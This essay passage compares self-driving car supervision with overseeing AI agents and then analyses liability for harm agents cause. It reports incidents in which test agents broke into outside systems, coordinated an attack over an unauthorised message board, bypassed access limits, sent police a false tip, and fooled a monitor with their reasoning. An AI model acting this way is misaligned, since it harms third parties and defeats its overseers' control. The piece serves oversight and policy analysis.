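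The share of dangerous errors that the supervisor missed, called *m* in the earlier discussion of test cars, was 86 percent. A supervisor with that miss rate would prevent only about one harmful action in seven.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to a *classifier*, software that judges whether an action is dangerous, and it blocked 89 percent. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that only to 89.6 percent, because they had refused just six of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

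The study probably underestimates how well people do in their own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment, had no project of their own to lose, and knew that somebody was evaluating them. A developer whose customer database is at stake has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, more careful users could catch three times the testers' 13.6 percent and remain far behind the classifier's 89 percent.

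Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

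Since August 2026 the classifier has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This resembles a Level 3 car handing control back to the driver, except that the agent can wait as long as the user needs.

The classifier also makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study suggests that this review helps only if people do more than click to approve.

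### When test agents reached real systems

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents under test acted on real computers belonging to other people. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI was evaluating its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's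 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI did not know about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had time to act earlier.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, and in September it added a fourth. An outside partner had built all the exercises and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked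 a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

According to Anthropic, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human taking part. One model could not abort its task, so it had no equivalent of a self-driving car's minimal risk condition (a safe stopped state), and it went on to break into outside systems.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its normal practice. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

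In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

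Most of Anthropic's summer cases resemble a company testing an empty car on a track it wrongly believes is closed, after telling the software that the pedestrians are dummies. The British test was closer to driverless testing on a public road. None of these cases had the equivalent of a safety driver who could have stopped the run before it did harm.

The companies were also slow to find out, whereas people at the scene notice when a car hits a cyclist. On 18 July a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police learned of it only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and came to light in August.

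Uber rarely watched the recordings of its drivers, and Anthropic has acknowledged a similar weakness. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

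These incidents are weak evidence of how a released agent behaves. In the break-ins, the testers had instructed the models to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards included in its customers' versions. The October cases are more relevant to ordinary use because their tasks were much less aggressive, but they also had much smaller effects.

The US government responded by requiring incident reports. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a new federal task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The resulting duty to report incidents, described in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), resembles NHTSA's crash-reporting order. There is still no equivalent of the permit that California requires a company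 to have before it starts testing self-driving cars.

### A staged release

A developer could borrow the better parts of the driving procedure without waiting for a law. The invoice agent shows how this might work.

The developer first defines what the agent may do, its operational design domain. For example, the agent might be allowed only to pay known suppliers up to $500. Software should enforce these limits wherever possible, and the agent's instructions should match them. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false. It also asks them to check that each task is possible, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around the rules. The agent also needs a safe way to give up.

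The next step is to choose the supervisor. For payments to known suppliers, a classifier could check each one and an employee could cancel it within 24 hours. The delay makes the employee far more useful, because a person can judge ten payments better in one list than through ten interruptions. A payment to a new bank account should wait for approval, with the old and new account details shown side by side.

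The developer then has to check that the supervisors are paying attention. It can occasionally insert a fake payment that will never go through and see whether the employee rejects it, as Anthropic did with its testers. This is like staging a hazard for a driver on a closed course, but it costs much less. An employee who approves the fake should lose the right to approve payments for a while, as with a good lockout in a car.

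Every refusal, cancellation and blocked action belongs in a log. Engineers can often restart an agent from just before the intervention and let it continue in a copy of the system, as many times as they like, whereas with a car they have to guess what a cyclist would have done if the safety driver hadn't braked. Anthropic ran a similar test on a model that had stopped its own attack after realising that the target was real. In most of the reruns the model continued the attack, so the good outcome was partly luck.

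METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

Finally, the developer decides in advance what evidence it needs before it relaxes the supervision. To show that the agent takes fewer than one harmful action per 100,000 tasks, it needs about 300,000 tasks without a harmful action, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 in 100,000). If one harmful action occurs, it needs about 474,000 tasks. A pilot with 1,000 companies that each give the agent 20 tasks a day would reach 300,000 in 15 days, whereas RAND's hundred test cars would need 12.5 years to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

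The developer must count the harmful payments that a supervisor stopped, because the 300,000 tasks have to be clean through the agent's own good behavior. It must also find the harmful payments that nobody stopped, and if its review detects only half of them, it needs 600,000 clean tasks. Reading 300,000 records at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people for a year, so software has to do most of the reviewing. Anthropic has shown that this is possible by scanning about 481 million records and having Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

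Monitoring software can make the same mistake as the agent it reviews. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of its most worrying incident, the monitor missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. A second person in a test car may also come to trust the driving software, as the driver may, but doesn't read the software's justifications for its actions.

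The arithmetic also assumes that harmful actions happen independently, but fraudsters don't act independently. If one finds a fake invoice that fools the agent, others can send it to every customer the next day. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models succeeded with the classifier on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would rule out a success rate above about 0.4 percent. But the testers used 72 scenarios ten times each, so it is more cautious to divide three by 72, which gives a limit of about 4 percent.

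| Stage | What the agent may do | Who supervises | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments | An employee sends each one | Replays of corrected payments show few harmful errors, and employees reject nearly all the fakes |
| 2 | Pay known suppliers up to $500 | A classifier, plus an employee who can cancel within 24 hours | 300,000 tasks with no harmful payment, including ones the supervisors stopped |
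| 3 | Pay any supplier up to $500 | A classifier, plus approval for each new account | The same again, with enough new accounts in the count |
| 4 | The same, without approval | A classifier, plus next-day review of a sample | Review continues, and a fixed number of harmful payments sends the agent back to stage 3 |

One harmful action per 100,000 tasks may still be too many, because an agent given 10 million tasks a day would take 100 harmful actions daily. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the police record crashes, but nobody seems to keep a similar count of bookkeepers' mistakes, so the developer has to choose a limit and justify it. The developer can at least go back a stage easily, by restoring the approvals with one update.

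### What developers say against it

Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users who must approve every action can't start a large task and walk away. That defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Business customers who adopted the classifier complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. A staged release doesn't require approval for every action. In the example, an employee approves each payment only in the first stage.

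Developers also worry that strict controls will lead users to switch them all off. The quarter of sessions that skip permission checks suggests that this already happens, much as Tesla owners wedged oranges into the steering wheel. The best answer is for the agent to ask permission only before irreversible actions. The other option is to isolate the agent from anything it could damage, but Anthropic describes this as high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

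Companies sell many agents as general assistants, which poses a harder problem because nobody can list in advance everything that a million people will ask for. A driving company can map a city, but a developer cannot do the same for office work. The developer can still limit actions, such as sending money or deleting records, without limiting topics, but this leaves gaps. A rule about payments or deletions would not have stopped the agent from submitting the form on the Philadelphia police website, which looked like any other web form.

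Developers release new models every few months, and evidence about an old model may not apply to its replacement. Tesla's owners face the same problem after a major software update. Replaying the old model's logged tasks with the new one would help, and a company with millions of users can collect 300,000 new tasks within days. A small developer can't, so a rule that required 300,000 from everybody would favour the largest companies. The rule could instead let small developers stay longer in the supervised stages.

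Competition is probably the strongest reason developers will resist. A company that spends two months in stage 2 may lose customers to one that skips it. According to Anthropic, a company can put safety before speed on its own, but preventing a race across the industry requires coordination with governments. California's permits solve this problem for cars by making every company drive the same supervised miles. The new federal reporting duty applies only after something has gone wrong, so it does little for a developer that would like to wait but fears its competitors won't.

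## Working out liability for harm done by an AI agent

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent receives a forged notice of new bank details and sends $40,000 to a fraudster, who disappears. The company asks the agent's developer for its money back. In a second case, the company has also given the agent access to a wholesaler's ordering system. The agent deletes records there, and the wholesaler spends $200,000 rebuilding them.

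The company resembles a Tesla owner at the wheel, because it chose the software and accepted the developer's terms. The wholesaler is more like the cyclist, who did not agree to any terms. But the wholesaler's loss is purely financial, and American law makes it much harder to recover for that than for a physical injury.

### What users agree to

AI developers mostly handle liability to their own users by contract. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic distinguishes what its models write ("Outputs") from what they do ("Actions"), and warns users not to rely on either "without independently confirming their accuracy". OpenAI's consumer terms have long required users to check output before using or sharing it, "using human review as appropriate". Both companies cap their liability to an individual user at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. Tesla's terms for robotaxi riders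 set a similar cap.

Business contracts commonly limit liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. A company that pays $100 a month for its agent could recover at most $1,200 of its $40,000 loss, or 3 percent. OpenAI's consumer terms also require any business that uses the service under those terms to cover OpenAI's costs from claims arising from that use. If the wholesaler sued OpenAI, the company could have to cover OpenAI's costs.

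These terms require more checking than most people will do. Someone who independently checked every action would save little time by using an agent, and developers advertise agents as a way to hand work over. Tesla had the same problem, because its manual described an attentive driver while the product encouraged drivers to pay less attention.

American courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, except for very serious misconduct. They are somewhat more willing to protect consumers from unfair terms. The terms cannot limit the wholesaler's claim because it never accepted them.

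### When the agent's act counts as the user's

In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal, with the principal's consent. The agent's authorized acts bind the principal. An AI agent isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

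Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. If a company's AI agent orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100, the company probably owes for 1,000, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake. The company could then try to recover the cost of the extra boxes from the agent's developer, subject to any limit on liability in their contract.

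A company also has to answer for what its AI system tells customers. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

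Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning extends easily to an agent that issues refunds or changes bookings. The decision is less helpful to the company that lost $40,000, because Air Canada was the business using the chatbot and the tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot's supplier should pay.

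California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". Maggy Krell, the legislator behind the bill, described it as a guardrail that would hold up as the technology evolved, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

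The law removes one defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The injured person still has to prove carelessness, a defect or some other basis for the claim. Defendants can still offer evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also raise the comparative fault of other parties.

The law doesn't let a developer argue that the agent acted by itself, but the developer can still argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable, which may bring back much of the excluded defence. That argument is weak for the forged bank details, because criminals have sent fake invoices for decades. It is stronger when an agent harms somebody in a way no tester had seen, but the public knows much less than developers do about what testers have seen.

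### Carelessness and purely financial losses

The company may have been negligent if it let the agent pay new accounts without any check. The developer may have been negligent if it released the agent after its tests had shown that the agent obeyed instructions hidden in invoices. The log should record what the agent read and did, so the facts may be easier to establish than in a car crash.

The wholesaler could face a bigger obstacle, because American courts usually refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to somebody who has no contract or special relationship with the defendant. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied that principle to a gas leak near Los Angeles. Local businesses had lost customers when thousands of residents moved out, but the court did not let them recover their lost income. It feared that if it did, there would be no sensible way to limit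 such claims.

Misleading statements are an exception, which is how Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from an airline he dealt with directly. The wholesaler can also argue that its records were property and that the agent damaged them. American courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, so the wholesaler's claim could depend on an issue that doesn't arise when a car hits a cyclist.

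A victim of an intrusion might instead sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which allows civil suits as well as criminal prosecution. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, the main difficulty is that the statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

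No court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks into a computer system by itself, according to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. On 5 August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. Those agents were working for the customers, so the ruling gives little guidance on cases where nobody sent the agent.

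### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability would spare the injured person from proving carelessness, but only if an agent is legally a product. American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, partly because it can resemble a service or speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, at least for defects in the app itself. The parties later settled.

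Florida then sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in a complaint with ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product claims as the most consequential. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help people an agent has physically injured. It would do much less for the company with the missing $40,000, because a buyer who has lost only money through a defective product must usually rely on the contract.

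### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled this question by legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The definition of a product now includes software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) confirms that this covers software as a service and AI systems, so an agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers qualifies.

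The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but three parts of the directive make this much easier. Suppose an agent organising a family's computer deletes 15 years of photographs.

- The family first presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must also protect trade secrets (Article 9).
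- The court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use (Article 10).
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely.

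The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still change its incentives. Under the directive, a maker that failed to hand over crash data, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, would risk losing the dispute over whether its product was defective.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features affects its safety. A developer stays liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and it can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms. An EU version of the $100 limit would therefore not affect the family's claim.

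The directive only compensates people, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises it, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Mismanages a home's heating, so that the pipes freeze and burst | Yes, as damage to private property |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge |
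| Gives a patient the wrong dose through a connected pump | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Sends a consumer's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends a company's $40,000 to a fraudster | No, because companies can't claim and the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a wholesaler's order records | No, because the data is for professional use |
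| Publishes someone's private messages | Not for the breach of privacy alone |

Most of what office agents do falls in the bottom four rows. The directive was written for products that injure people or damage their homes, so it fits a delivery robot or a self-driving car much better than an agent that handles money. It also excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

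Claimants with other losses have to use national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the member states failed to agree. Europe therefore has no common rule on who pays for the losses agents are most likely to cause.

### Europe's human-oversight duty

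The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

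The human oversight required by the Act is closer to a good safety-driver programme than to a button marked "approve". An approval step as weak as the one in Anthropic's study would be hard to call effective oversight. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of problems that overseers must catch, and regulators may accept a well-documented procedure without testing whether overseers notice anything.

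These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed areas cover an agent that rejects job applicants but not one that pays invoices.

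Once the oversight duties apply, they could also help injured people. If a medical device breached Article 14 and the missing oversight was meant to prevent the patient's injury, the patient could ask the court to presume that the device was defective. A rejected job applicant couldn't use this presumption, because the product directive doesn't cover discrimination alone.

### California's case against OpenAI

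California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit is the most important American attempt so far to hold a developer responsible for what its agents did on their own, though it concerns test agents rather than a released product.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed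 only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The complaint also describes harm to other websites. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), it alleges that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for several days in May. Agents allegedly also made about 17,000 edits to a wiki.

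Bonta relies on two legal theories. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public with promises of strict controls and constant oversight. The other is public nuisance, or interference with a right the community shares. The state argues that internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

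Under either theory, the state doesn't have to prove that a particular person was injured, that OpenAI intended the break-in, or that an agent was a defective product. The state also anticipates the argument that the attack was unforeseeable, dismissing talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Alan Raul, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, told MLex (2026) in August, before the suit, that applying consumer-protection laws to an internal test that didn't directly affect consumers would be a "stretch". He also doubted that the Hugging Face incident would be the best test of public nuisance. The state's emphasis on misleading promises looks like a response to his first objection, because customers did receive those promises. The state will still have to show that the promises were false when OpenAI made them, not merely that the company's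 controls failed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs have the same problem, which is relevant to what the industry could reasonably have done in 2026, but Tesla made a similar argument about other carmakers in *Benavides* and still lost at trial. No court appears to have ruled on California's allegations yet.

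The state wants an order that changes how OpenAI works, the surrender of related profits, restitution, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties for the two companies would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, which could produce a very large sum. The penalties would go to the public authorities, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for the cost of repairing its systems.

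Four nonprofit groups filed a broader suit the same month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a damages award after such an incident might exceed what any company could pay, so preventing the incident would matter far more than deciding who pays for it.

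### Which arguments against Tesla would work against an agent's developer

The *Benavides* plaintiffs persuaded a jury that Tesla had made it too easy for an inattentive driver to rely on Autopilot. Several of their arguments would apply to AI agents.

The argument about the name "Autopilot" would apply easily to AI agents. Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", and people don't normally check every line that an engineer writes. If a developer sells an agent as a replacement for an employee but its terms tell users to confirm everything, a lawyer can point out the contradiction. Judge Chhabria's view that "Autopilot" was misleading in itself would help customers argue that they had relied on the agent's name.

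Executives' claims could hurt developers in two ways. Boasts about what agents can do raise ordinary buyers' expectations, as Musk's did. Warnings about danger could help prove that a company knew of a risk and went ahead, which matters for punitive damages. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on possible catastrophe. But general warnings are weak evidence that a company knew about a specific fault. In *Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused punitive damages against Tesla despite years of public debate about Autopilot.

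The argument about use outside the intended tasks also applies to AI agents. Tesla's car let George McGee use Autosteer on a road that its manual ruled out. A developer whose terms ban payments to unknown accounts, but whose agent can still make them, is in nearly the same position, because the software can easily recognise a new account. But a general assistant is harder to judge, because no one could write a list of forbidden tasks that the software would reliably recognise.

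The strongest parallel with Tesla's case is the weak check on the human supervisor's attention. Tesla had a record of McGee's lockouts, and developers now have Anthropic's published study of approval requests. A developer that relies on repeated approvals alone will struggle to say it didn't know this check was weak. Software that blocks most dangerous commands is already on the market, so plaintiffs could point to a feasible safer design. In 2019 Tesla could at least say that almost no other carmaker watched drivers with a camera.

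Punishing companies for publishing results like those in Anthropic's study would discourage them from looking for problems. Courts should therefore give credit to a company that measured the problem and changed its default. The study counts much more strongly against a company that read it and did nothing.

Other parts of the *Benavides* case would not transfer to AI agents. The plaintiffs sued over a death and a serious injury, whereas an agent's mistakes usually lose money or data, and American courts heavily restrict claims for such losses. Punitive damages would probably be smaller too, since states such as Florida tie them to the compensation. Many agent users are professionals, whom courts expect to understand their tools, and their employers have signed contracts that limit liability. But an agent that controls a pump, a vehicle or a building could cause physical harm, and most of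 the arguments that worked against Tesla would then apply.

### Whether a human approver protects the company

Keeping a person to approve the agent's actions helps the developer far more than the company that employs the approver.

Suppose an employee of the company clicks "approve" on the deletion of the wholesaler's records without reading the request. Assume the wholesaler can claim its $200,000, and a jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the employee and 40 percent on the developer for an unclear request. The company owes $120,000 for its employee's share, and the developer owes $80,000. Without an approver, the jury might still have blamed the company for giving the agent that access, but would probably have put more of the fault on the developer.

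The difference is greater if the deleted records were the company's own. The employee's 60 percent share of the fault counts against the company, so in most states it would recover nothing, like a Tesla driver who bears most of the fault for an Autopilot crash. The employee's approval can therefore spare the developer from paying anything, even though the developer was 40 percent to blame.

Developers shouldn't rely too much on this. Since 86 percent of the professionals in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command, a jury could decide that the employee acted as most people would have, and that the design was at fault for asking for approval too often. The developer would have a much better defence if its agent asked rarely, showed the old and new bank details side by side, and gave the employee time to think.

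In Europe, having a person approve an agent's actions gives the developer less protection against claims by injured consumers. The directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less even if a third party contributed to the damage. If a hospital employee wrongly approves a dose chosen by a defective agent, the patient can collect full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital. The manufacturer owes less only if the injured person was careless.

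Having an employee approve an agent's actions could even make matters worse for the employer under hacking law. If an agent breaks into a system by itself, the victim may struggle to find anyone who intended it. If an employee read and approved the request, a court can examine what the employee knew, and prosecutors would find the employee much easier to charge than the developer. That employee could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, especially if they approve hundreds of requests a day and didn't understand the one that mattered.
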